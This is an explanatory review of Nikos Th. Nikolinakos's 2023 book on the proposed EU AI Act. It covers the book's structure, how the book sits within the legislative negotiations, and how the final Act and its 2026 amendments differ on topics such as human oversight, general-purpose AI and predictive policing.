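# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos's Book on the EU AI Act: Aims, Structure and Reception

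## What is the book, who wrote it and whom is it for?

*EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* is a 741-page legal monograph by Nikos Th. Nikolinakos, a lawyer in Athens. Springer published the hardback on 7 July 2023 as volume 53 of its Law, Governance and Technology Series. The book covers the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and the EU policy documents that came before it, starting with a European Parliament resolution on robotics from February 2017.

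The book came out before the AI Act became law. Nikolinakos mainly analyses the proposed AI Act, a draft that the European Commission had published in April 2021 and that the other EU institutions were still debating. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Vangelista (2025) notes in *Introduction to the European Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### How the EU makes a law

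The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. It is politically independent, at least formally. The Parliament and the Council then amend the draft and have to agree on a single text, which is why the Council of the EU calls them co-legislators in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Citizens elect the Parliament directly, while the Council represents the governments of the member states, as the International Center for Law & Economics explains in *Lawmaking and Legislative Procedure in the European Union*. A member of the European Parliament and a national interior minister may therefore read a clause on police use of facial recognition differently, and both have a say in its wording.

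In the formal procedure, the Parliament first accepts or amends the Commission's draft, and the Council then accepts or amends the result. If the Council makes changes, the text returns to the Parliament for a second reading. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* describes a faster route, in which representatives of all three institutions meet informally in "trilogues" to seek an early deal. The Council and the Parliament each need a position before they can negotiate. The Council's is called its "general approach", and the Parliament builds its position from amendments by its committees and political groups. Both produce amended drafts, or compromise proposals, along the way, so anyone following a single article of the AI Act through 2022 had to track several competing versions.

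An EU regulation binds everyone it covers, in full, and applies directly in every EU country. A directive binds countries only to a result and leaves them to write their own national rules. Recommendations and opinions bind nobody, as EUR-Lex explains in *EU legal instruments*. Lawyers call such non-binding guidance soft law, and they usually extend the term to policy communications, parliamentary resolutions and ethics guidelines. A company that ignored the ethics guidelines an EU expert group issued in 2019 broke no law, but one that breaches the AI Act can be fined. Nikolinakos covers both soft law and binding law, starting with soft law.

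Both the draft and the final AI Act sort AI systems by the risk they pose. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring and systems that manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are legal but must meet strict requirements, including on data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. All remaining systems count as minimal risk, and for these the Act relies mostly on voluntary codes of conduct.

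### The author

Nikolinakos is the managing partner of Nikolinakos & Partners, an Athens law firm that specialises in technology, telecommunications and competition law. The book's front matter also lists him as affiliated with the NETMODE Lab, a computer networks laboratory at the National Technical University of Athens, where he has been a visiting lecturer. He received his first law degree from the University of Athens and his master's degree and doctorate from the University of Edinburgh.

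Nikolinakos has spent most of his career in telecoms regulation. He advised the Greek telecoms regulator, EETT, on competition law and regulatory policy, was general counsel for a large telecoms operator and internet provider, and has consulted for governments, regulators, companies and the European Commission. According to *Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, the profile his firm supplied to the lawyers' directory The Legal 500, he also worked as a senior draftsman when Greece and Cyprus turned the EU's electronic communications rules into national law. That work is directly relevant to the book because it involved making phrases negotiated in Brussels work in a statute.

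These accounts come from the author's own side, so they are favourable. Chambers' *Nikos Nikolinakos* (2024), a review by a rival directory, is drier but broadly consistent with them. It describes him as a lawyer whom major telecoms operators like to hire and who advises on data protection, telecoms and media law, and the installation of antenna sites.

The firm also works for large technology companies. The Legal 500 has named Twitter, Meta and Netflix among the firm's key clients. In its own entry there, *Nikolinakos & Partners Law Firm*, the firm offers advice on complying with the AI Act and representation for online platforms before courts and regulators. These ties are relevant because the book weighs the demands of corporations against those of consumer groups and civil society, but they don't show that it favours corporations.

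The AI Act book is the second of three long books totalling about 2,100 pages. The first, Nikolinakos (2006), *EU competition law and regulation in the converging telecommunications, media and IT sectors*, is a 720-page study from Kluwer Law International about former telecoms monopolies that shut out competitors, and how regulators should respond as telephone, broadcasting and computing businesses merged into one another. The third, Nikolinakos (2024), *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age*, appeared in the same Springer series as the AI Act book and covers a related subject. The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do to keep AI systems from causing harm, while liability law determines who pays when harm occurs. The 2024 book examines why victims struggle to prove fault when a system is opaque and acts with some autonomy.

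### What the background suggests about the approach

What follows is inference from the author's other work and from the book's table of contents.

Nikolinakos seems to have used the same method since his doctorate. In his thesis, Nikolinakos (2004), *EU competition law and sector-specific regulation in the converging communications industry*, he began with the history of EU telecoms policy from 1987 to 1998, as set out in the main policy documents. He ended with a commentary on directives that were still proposals, and tested them against principles that respondents to a public consultation had endorsed: legal certainty, flexibility, continuity and transparency. The AI Act book and the 2024 book on liability have much the same structure, with policy history first and then a close reading of a draft law alongside the comments of interested parties.

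The book also appears to be based mainly on official documents. Almost every chapter ends with a list headed "Legal, Policy Documents and Other Sources", and several have no separate list of academic references. The chapter on the Commission's 2020 White Paper is nearly 70 pages long, but its academic list is headed "Reference", in the singular, which suggests it has only one entry. The "other sources" may include some scholarly work, but readers hoping for sustained engagement with other academics will probably be disappointed.

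His policy leanings are harder to guess. The contents pages give only weak support for the idea that he is wary of strict rules for AI, which his client list and thesis might lead one to expect. The thesis concluded that converging communications markets needed a "light-touch and predictable" framework. "Light-touch" appears again in one of the book's headings, but there it describes, fairly, the duties the proposed AI Act places on low-risk systems. Other headings point the other way. In one, Nikolinakos notes that the high-risk category is limited to harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and then asks, "What About Environmental and Societal Impacts?" In another, he puts a question mark after the use of AI for predictive policing. He seems to be considering whether the Commission's draft was too narrow, though the headings alone don't show what he concludes.

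### What the book sets out to do

Springer's back-cover text lists three aims but directly attributes only one to the author, the view that AI needs a legal framework which "promotes innovation and investment" and also deals with the risks of particular uses. This view is not very distinctive. The Commission organised its 2020 White Paper around the same two goals, which it called an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", and few people in the debate would have said they opposed either. The disagreements were over questions such as which systems should count as high-risk and who should bear the cost of checking them.

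The book also aims to connect policy with law. Springer presents it as essential for understanding the relationship between the two, with particular attention to the EU's ethical framework for AI. That framework is based on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and it treats trust as a precondition for technology that serves people. Connecting policy with law is useful in practice because the expert group's guidelines list human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency among their key requirements, and the proposed AI Act makes all four legal duties for high-risk systems. The voluntary guidelines can therefore help a lawyer understand what "human oversight" might mean in a binding text. But courts interpret the regulation as passed, and earlier guidelines are at best an aid to reading it.

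The book's most ambitious aim is to explain why the institutions and interest groups disagreed. To do this, Nikolinakos compares the Commission's draft with the Council's successive compromise proposals, up to its general approach of December 2022, and with the amendments that committees and political groups put forward in the Parliament. He also draws on comments from national authorities, companies, business and consumer associations and non-profit organisations. He seems to give more space to the more disputed topics. In the section on banned practices, social scoring, which the draft prohibited, gets about two pages, while police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, gets about 27. The latter was one of the most contested parts of the draft, because the Commission proposed a ban with exceptions and many in the Parliament wanted to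 remove the exceptions.

One reason for caution about the publisher's text is that a good part of it is recycled from the abstract for Nikolinakos's 2006 telecoms book. That abstract also mentions "numerous legislative and policy documents", the comments of "all interested parties" and insight into "the often contradictory interests of market players". The 2023 version replaces "market players" with "stakeholders". Both texts close with nearly the same prediction that the book will serve readers for years. The reuse doesn't make the description false, and the table of contents supports most of it. But the wording is better evidence of how Nikolinakos and his publishers like to present his books than of what he concluded about the AI Act.

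The 2006 abstract set out a diagnosis (telecoms markets fail because incumbents abuse their position and because technologies are converging) and a remedy (specially designed competition rules plus targeted regulation of the sector). The description of the AI Act book contains neither and instead promises comparison, detail and balance. That fits a book meant mainly to document and explain a negotiation, with any proposals of the author's own spread across the discussion of individual provisions.

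### The intended readers

Neither the front matter nor the back cover names an audience, so the readership has to be inferred. The most direct evidence is a bookseller's catalogue entry that lists Nikolinakos's book under "Professional and scholarly" and "Professional & Vocational". These broad labels show little more than that nobody expected it to sell as popular reading. A German bookseller gives the target group of his 2024 liability book as "Professional/practitioner", which hints at who buys his work.

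The series description suggests a somewhat wider readership. The series editors, Pompeu Casanovas and Giovanni Sartor, want to bring research in information technology law closer to the technology that lawyers use, and they invite work on technical subjects such as computational models of legal reasoning. Nikolinakos's book is at the legal end of that range, with headings about principles, policy documents, duties and authorities. An engineer could learn from it which records a high-risk system would have to keep, but probably not how to design a system that keeps them.

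Roughly 130 pages of the book cover the requirements for high-risk systems and which company in the supply chain has to meet them. That is far more than a general reader needs, but about what a lawyer advising a software manufacturer would want. The long comparisons of draft wordings would suit officials, lobbyists and researchers who study how the EU legislates. Postgraduate students of technology law are also likely readers, especially through university libraries, since the July 2024 paperback costs about €88 and the hardback considerably more.

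A newcomer to EU law could get through the early chapters, which start from the benefits and dangers of AI and follow events in order. But the chapter on the proposed AI Act takes up more than half the book and goes through the draft provision by provision, so most people will want to look things up in it rather than read it straight through. The epigraph is a line from Hesiod, in untranslated Greek, about the gods having put sweat in front of excellence. Nikolinakos may have chosen it with his own labour or the reader's in mind.

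## How is the book organised and what does each part cover?

The book has four parts and eight chapters, and it discusses EU policy documents roughly in order of publication. Part I covers 2017 to early 2019, Part II the ethics guidelines of April 2019, Part III two long texts from 2020, and Part IV the Commission's proposals of April 2021 and the negotiations that followed. The first three parts are each about 100 pages long, while Part IV is more than 430.

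| Part | Chapter | First page | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1. Introduction: benefits and risks of AI | 3 | 20 |
| I | 2. The first EU policy documents | 23 | 75 |
| II | 3. Ethical principles for trustworthy AI | 101 | 65 |
| II | 4. Putting the principles into practice | 167 | 40 |
| III | 5. The Commission's 2020 White Paper | 211 | 70 |
| III | 6. The Parliament's 2020 draft regulation | 281 | 25 |
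| IV | 7. The 2021 Coordinated Plan | 309 | 20 |
| IV | 8. The proposed AI Act and the compromise proposals | 327 | 415 |

Chapter 8, on the proposed Act, runs from page 327 to the end of the book on page 741 and takes up about 56% of the total. Its number varies between sources, which can confuse anyone following up a citation. The table follows the book's printed contents, where the introduction is Chapter 1. At least one library catalogue entry and the bookseller Books Express leave the introduction unnumbered and list seven chapters, so the chapter appears there as Chapter 7.

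### Part I: the first policy documents

After a short introduction, the history starts with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017. Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on robots, mainly to settle who pays when a robot causes harm. It suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, backed by a compensation fund. It also asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots and an EU agency for robotics and AI, and annexed a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers.

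The most famous idea in the resolution was that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. Parliament wanted the Commission to study this as one of six options, but under the same resolution, responsibility must for now lie with a human. The Commission could decline the whole request if it gave reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017). Members also voted down a tax on robot owners to support workers who lost their jobs.

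Nikolinakos gives the resolution about seven pages and the Commission's follow-up about one. He then briefly covers a public consultation, an October 2017 summit of EU leaders and an April 2018 declaration. In that declaration, 25 European countries said they intended to promote a collective response to AI, as Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’*, a comparison of EU and US policy.

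About two-thirds of Chapter 2 covers two documents from 2018. The first is the Commission's communication on AI, which set the three priorities that Nikolinakos uses as sub-headings: strengthening European technology and industry, preparing for changes in work and society, and providing a legal and ethical framework in line with EU values. The second is the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, which the Commission drew up with the member states to carry out that strategy. The plan's aims included pooling data and raising public and private investment to at least €20 billion a year over the next decade, according to a later Commission text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019).

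Very little of this is law, but it shows that rules were only one of three priorities in 2018. The other two concerned investment and jobs.

### Part II: the ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to help carry out its strategy, and on 8 April 2019 the group presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. An online summary, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the guidelines' three chapters go from the most abstract to the most concrete. Nikolinakos keeps this order.

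Chapter 3 covers fundamental rights and the four principles that the experts based on them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means, roughly, that people should be able to find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. Nikolinakos presents two other sets of principles alongside these four, one from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, and one from the scientific committee of AI4People. A short section covers conflicts between principles. For example, a city might reduce violence by putting cameras everywhere but leave its residents less free.

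Chapter 4 covers the seven requirements meant to put the principles into practice. The first is "human agency and oversight". The other six, as Roberts and colleagues summarise them, are that systems be safe and reliable, protect privacy and handle data properly, be explainable, avoid unfair bias, and benefit society and the environment, and that someone be accountable for what the systems do.

The guidelines also include an assessment list, a set of questions developers can use to check their own systems. Nikolinakos first explains the seven requirements and then shows how to assess them. Even together, the two passes take about 34 pages, while the four principles in Chapter 3 take 42. The balance is slightly odd for a practising lawyer, because the requirements are much closer than the principles to the rules later set out in the AI Act.

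### Part III: from guidelines to draft laws

The title of Part III describes a shift from "a Soft-Law Approach Towards a Legislative Process". Chapter 5 covers the White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission set out options for regulating AI and invited comments. Nikolinakos spends about three pages on its plans for investment and research and nearly 60 on its plans for regulation. The longest discussion, about 36 pages, concerns the scope of a future law.

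On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution asking the Commission to propose a regulation on ethical principles for AI, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The resolution included a complete draft of the regulation, with recitals (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) and articles. Under this draft, an independent authority in each country would have assessed high-risk technologies and issued a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that passed.

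The reasoning appears in the committee report behind the vote, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The committee called the expert group's guidance "a good starting point" but argued that it could not ensure that companies act fairly or guarantee people effective protection. In the committee's view, ethical principles work only if they are written into law and someone is responsible for checking compliance. This is the clearest explanation in these documents of why the EU moved from soft law to binding law, and it explains why the book includes Chapter 6 even though the Parliament's draft never became law.

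The headings of Chapter 6 largely follow the Parliament's list of principles, from human control through gender equality and environmental sustainability to the right to redress. The book's title also seems to come from the Parliament's draft, which uses the phrase "artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies" throughout.

On the same day, the Parliament adopted a second resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The book has no separate chapter on it, although the resolution returns to the question of who pays for the damage, which is where the book's history begins. Nikolinakos devoted his next book to that subject.

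### Part IV: the proposed AI Act

Part IV opens with the book's shortest chapter, on the 2021 Coordinated Plan. The Commission published this update of the 2018 plan on the same day as the proposed Act. Its four objectives are to create good conditions for developing and using AI, help research reach the market, make sure that AI works for people, and build European leadership in sectors where AI matters most.

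Chapter 8 begins with the reasons for the proposed Act and then covers its scope. The draft applied to anyone who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they were based, and to systems whose output people used in the EU, but it left out military AI. The definition of AI takes up 18 pages. Roberts and colleagues called the definition "extremely broad" because it included statistical approaches, so the Act might have caught software that few people would call AI.

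The book next covers the risk-based approach in a short section and prohibited practices in 38 pages. The Commission proposed four bans, two of them on manipulation. Nikolinakos then devotes 33 pages to which systems count as high-risk and 65 to the requirements for them, from risk management to cybersecurity.

The next section covers technical standards in only 12 pages. Companies may care about it more than most sections, because the proposed Act would presume that a system built to an official European standard meets the matching legal requirement. Following a standard is usually easier than working out what a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for a particular product.

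The chapter's longest section, at 69 pages, deals with duties along the supply chain. More than half of it is about providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The rest covers importers, distributors, product manufacturers and "users", which in the draft meant organisations using a system, not the people affected by it. A brief section also covers general-purpose AI.

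After the transparency duties and codes of conduct for less risky systems, the chapter has 36 pages on governance, including a European AI board, national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Market surveillance takes up 24 pages and penalties only five, although the proposed fines went up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The chapter then covers measures to support innovation, chiefly regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. It ends with about 40 pages on the negotiations and a long list of documents.

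This order differs slightly from that of the proposed Act. The Commission put transparency duties in Title IV and codes of conduct in Title IX, but Nikolinakos treats them together because both concern lower-risk systems. He also covers the innovation measures after the penalties, whereas the draft placed them before governance.

### Human oversight, from principle to duty

Human oversight appears in every part of the book, so it shows how the parts connect. The earliest version is in the 2017 resolution, where the Parliament considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This was a political statement that did not require anyone to act.

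In the 2019 guidelines, human agency and oversight became the first of the seven requirements, which Nikolinakos discusses in section 4.1.1. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, AI systems should empower people, allow them to make informed decisions and be subject to proper oversight. Developers could use the assessment list to check how well a system met the requirements, but they did not have to.

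The Parliament then adopted the experts' vocabulary. An early draft of its 2020 resolution, which the civil liberties group Statewatch has posted online, said that AI "should always respect human agency and oversight". By October this had become Article 7 of the committee's draft regulation, the subject of section 6.3.1 in the book. The article required high-risk technologies to be developed and used in a way that guarantees "full human oversight at any time" and lets people regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the system. A recital added that technical complexity should never prevent the people using a system from at least shutting it down safely.

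"Should" became "shall", but it was still hard to tell what the duty required. A bank's fraud filter may check thousands of payments a minute, and no employee could oversee every decision "fully" and "at any time". It isn't really clear from the text whether the bank would break the law by running the filter.

The Commission's version is Article 14 of the proposed Act, which Nikolinakos covers in section 8.7.6. It is less demanding but more detailed. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that something has gone wrong, resist the tendency to trust the output too readily, override the output, and stop the system. The aim, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the EU is doing to foster human-centric AI* (2021), is to prevent or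 minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the bank's filter counted as high-risk, the bank would need trained staff, a usable interface and a way to switch the filter off, but not a person reviewing every payment.

Nikolinakos gives oversight the most space where the duty is most concrete. It gets eleven pages under the proposed Act, compared with about three under the guidelines' requirements and one or two under the Parliament's draft.

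The sequence alone doesn't prove that each text led to the next. The link between the guidelines and the Act is fairly secure, since recital 27 of the final law (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website) describes the seven principles of 2019 as a contribution to the design of trustworthy AI. The Parliament's influence on Article 14 is less clear. "Full" oversight "at any time" sounds like the Parliament's line from 2017, and the Commission did not adopt it.

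### What the method offers and what it costs

A document-by-document history shows what was dropped along the way, which someone who read only the proposed Act could easily miss. The 2019 guidelines, written by the EU's own experts, treated societal and environmental well-being as a requirement on the same level as human oversight, and the Parliament kept environmental sustainability in its 2020 draft. None of the proposed Act's requirements for high-risk systems covers it. The Commission left it to voluntary codes of conduct, and Roberts and colleagues criticised the EU for not addressing the greenhouse gas emissions from training AI models.

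The method also makes the book easy to check. The headings of Chapters 2 to 6 closely follow the official texts, so a reader can compare the relevant section with the original, which is free online, and see what Nikolinakos adds.

But official documents contain only what their authors agreed to publish. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) cite reports from members of the expert group that industry pressure had led it to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its policy recommendations. They also note that a leaked version of the White Paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition that was missing from the final version. Nikolinakos may discuss both changes, but neither has a heading, and a history based on published texts can easily miss changes like these.

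The choice of documents also suggests that the AI Act grew out of earlier work on robotics and ethics. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius instead trace its political origin to 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be President of the Commission, promised legislation on AI. They add that much of the Act's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on product safety, as do the authorities that enforce it. On this account, the ethics guidelines explain some of the Act's aims, while its system of standards, certification and market surveillance comes from the law on products such as toys and lifts. Nikolinakos covers that system at length in Chapter 8, but he doesn't treat product safety law separately in the history that precedes it. This seems to me the more serious weakness of the book's design, since lawyers who apply the Act will spend much of their time on those parts.

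This organisation is most clearly inconvenient for someone who wants a quick answer about one article. The headings in Chapter 8 don't include article numbers, so a lawyer with a question about Article 14 has to know that it concerns human oversight. The table of contents lists no index, and the last references start on page 739 of 741, which leaves hardly any room for one. The eleven pages on Article 14 are easy to find by their heading, but related material is in Chapters 4 and 6, in the section on users' duties, and possibly in the account of the negotiations. Readers with an electronic copy can avoid much of this problem by searching the text, which hardback readers can't do.

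Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius instead take the proposed Act one risk level at a time and ask what each rule would do in practice. They argue, for example, that the bans on manipulation would have little effect, because the bans apply only where a system is likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and few vendors would admit to intending to distort anyone's behaviour. They reach that verdict within three pages and say much less than Nikolinakos about where the rule came from. His conclusions to Parts I, II and III take only a page or two each, so readers who want his verdicts will mostly have to look for them in his discussion of each document.

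## How did the book's timing fit the negotiations, and what did the final law change?

Springer published the hardback about three weeks after the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act and five months before the negotiators agreed on a text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its draft |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
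| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 7 July 2023 | Springer publishes the hardback |
| 9 December 2023 | The Parliament and the Council reach an informal agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament endorses the agreed text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council endorses it |
| 13 June 2024 | Both institutions sign the Act |
| 7 July 2024 | Springer publishes the paperback |
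| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The documentation service European Sources Online gives the dates from the Council's general approach to the Act's publication. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act itself, has its dates of signature and publication on its first page. The book's two dates come from the book trade and are a little less certain.

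### Where the book stops

The latest event in the publisher's description of Nikolinakos's book is the Council's adoption of its general approach on 6 December 2022. The publisher also promises to reveal the position the Parliament "is likely to adopt", so the cut-off must fall between that date and the Parliament's vote on 14 June 2023. A publisher needs time to edit and typeset 741 pages, so early 2023 is the best guess for the last substantial changes, but only a guess.

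Section 8.16, "Latest Developments", fits this dating. It has 19 pages on how the Council prepared its compromise proposal, 16 on how the Parliament was preparing its own, and a conclusion of about five pages. The Council had finished its work by then. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hoffmeister, 2023), a paper for an institute at Berlin's Humboldt University, traces the Council's talks from their start under the Portuguese presidency in early 2021, through the Slovenian and French presidencies, to their end under the Czech one. In the Parliament, two committees jointly led the work and three others contributed. Nikolinakos thus had many sets of amendments to sort through and could only estimate which would survive.

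Hoffmeister's much shorter paper was finished in August 2023, so it covers the Parliament's final position, which the book does not. Neither covers the outcome of the trilogue.

The paperback almost certainly has the same text as the hardback. An Austrian bookseller lists it as a "2023" edition of 741 pages and still describes the negotiations as "forthcoming", seven months after they ended. The bookseller dates its release to five days before the Official Journal published the law. Despite its subtitle, "The AI Act", the book describes the drafts, not the final law.

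### What survived and what moved

Much of what Nikolinakos describes became law. The requirements for high-risk systems kept their article numbers, including Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data governance and Article 14 on human oversight, so a lawyer can read the book's discussion of them alongside the enacted text without much trouble.

Other article and annex numbers changed between the draft and the Act. Annex I of the draft listed the techniques that counted as AI, but Annex I of the Act lists the product safety laws that were in the draft's Annex II. The transparency duties moved from Article 52 to Article 50, regulatory sandboxes from Article 53 to Article 57, and fines from Article 71 to Article 99. The draft's "users" became "deployers", and the maximum fine rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

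The list of prohibited practices grew from four to eight in the trilogue, and to nine in 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows. Three of the additions made in the trilogue have no heading in the book:

- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race

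The fourth addition concerns predictive policing, which does have a heading.

The final law kept the Commission's proposed ban, with exceptions, on live facial recognition by the police. The Parliament had also wanted to ban "post" identification, in which police identify people from recordings later. Hoffmeister argued that the distinction makes little difference to demonstrators, since either kind could put them off attending the next protest. The Act treats later identification as high-risk instead of banning it.

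### The definition of an AI system

The Commission's draft defined AI as software that was developed with listed techniques and produced outputs for "human-defined objectives". The list included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches, and the Commission could update it without a new law. Hoffmeister objected that this gave the Commission very wide discretion over the scope of the whole regulation.

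The Council removed the statistical approaches and the power to add new techniques. It also required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to achieve its objectives. The Parliament dropped the whole list and borrowed from the OECD's definition. Its version covered any machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs for explicit or implicit objectives.

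Article 3(1) of the final Act is closest to the Parliament's version. It covers machine-based systems designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, and adds that they may adapt after deployment. But it also requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and inference was in the Council's definition, not the Parliament's.

The change affects the sort of software that led Roberts and colleagues to call the draft definition too broad. A tax calculator that only follows rules written by its programmers falls outside the Act because it infers nothing. A simple statistical model for credit scoring is a harder case. The draft covered it because its technique was on the list, but under the Act a lawyer has to ask whether the model infers, and the Commission has published guidelines to help with such questions. Nikolinakos's discussion of the definition is still useful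 for understanding the reasons behind the argument, but not for deciding whether such a model infers.

### General-purpose AI

The book differs most from the final law on general-purpose AI. Nikolinakos gives the topic one subsection, 8.9.2, which starts on page 530 and ends by page 534. The final Act has a separate chapter on it, Articles 51 to 56.

The Commission's draft did not mention general-purpose AI, and its design made the technology hard to cover. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. The developer of a large language model has no such purpose in mind. As Hoffmeister explains, if another company adapted the model for recruitment, that company might become the provider and take on all the duties, leaving the original developer with none, even though the developer had chosen the training data and knew the model best.

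The Council tried to close this gap in its general approach by applying the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that *might* be used for a high-risk purpose, in a form that the Commission would specify later. But developers could avoid these requirements by stating in good faith, in the instructions for use, that they excluded all high-risk uses. Hoffmeister found it surprising that "a mere contract disclaimer" could release a developer from its legal duties. The Council's text also exempted systems built only for research but covered open-source models, many of which come from research institutions.

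OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted this text. The Parliament, which had another half-year to react, proposed a new Article 28b with nine duties for providers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, document their models thoroughly and give clear instructions to companies building on them. Hoffmeister's heading for this part of the debate includes the phrase "Chat GPT Effect", and the sequence of drafts supports it.

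Hoffmeister worried that the Parliament's proposed duties would fall on every developer of a foundation model and so strengthen the largest companies, which could most easily afford to comply. Hoffmeister favoured Kai Zenner's proposal to put the extra duties only on a few "systemic" models, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does with very large online platforms.

The final Act also has two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them fail, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models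 against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). This structure closely resembles Zenner's proposal, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the negotiators took the idea from it.

So the Act attaches these duties to the model, whereas the Council had attached them to a system's possible uses. A developer can no longer avoid them with a disclaimer, although Article 25 keeps a limited version of that exception. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help it comply, unless the provider had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed in this way.

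The placement of Nikolinakos's subsection in the section on dividing duties along the supply chain reflects the older view. Its heading uses the Council's term, "General Purpose AI Systems". This placement was reasonable in early 2023, but someone advising a model developer today would need Articles 51 to 56, for which the book provides only background.

### Predictive policing

Nikolinakos puts question marks after three topics that the final law has since at least partly settled. The first to appear in the book is the use of AI for predictive policing, in section 8.5.3.

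Hoffmeister's case for a ban rested partly on feedback loops, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had described. If the police patrol one district more, they may record more burglaries there. A system trained on those records will predict more burglaries in that district, so the police will send more patrols and record more crime. The paper also cited a 2023 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court as a ruling against predictive policing, though it concerned the rules on automated data analysis in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. The Parliament wanted a ban, and Hoffmeister expected the Council to resist.

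The resulting Article 5(1)(d) narrowly bans systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also doesn't cover forecasts of burglaries by street, because they concern places rather than individuals. The district in the example above could therefore still get extra patrols and the feedback loop that comes with them.

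### Complaints to authorities

The Commission's draft gave people no right to complain to an authority about an AI system. Countries could have set up their own procedures, but protection would have varied across the EU. Both the Council and the Parliament added a right to complain, so the final law was already likely to include one by the time Nikolinakos wrote section 8.12.8, "Lodging Complaints Directly with the Relevant Authorities?"

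Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority (text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected, so a consumer group could complain about recruitment software that none of its members had encountered.

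But the right is weaker than the one in EU data protection law, which Hoffmeister had cited as the model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority must investigate a complaint as far as appropriate and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome. Article 85 of the AI Act requires only that authorities take complaints into account in their surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures, so in practice the right may amount to little more than being able to report a problem.

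### Testing in real-world conditions

In section 8.14.3, Nikolinakos considers whether companies should be able to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, an option the Council had added to the draft. For example, a company might want to try exam-marking software in a few schools before putting it on the market.

Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions outside regulatory sandboxes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the original version covered the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education and employment, and required a testing plan. The authority must approve the plan, the test can normally last no more than six months, and participants generally have to give informed consent. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions so that,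 for example, a pupil could not fail a year because of the trial.

In 2026 the EU extended Article 60 to many products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for products such as cars and aircraft if they first set up a national framework. The answer to Nikolinakos's question is therefore more clearly yes than it was when the Act passed.

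### The law in December 2026

These extensions belong to the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amends the AI Act. The Commission put it forward on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). As the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the institutions separated it from a larger package and hurried it through so that the new deadlines would take effect before 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply that day. The package's proposed changes to data protection and cybersecurity law were still under negotiation in August.

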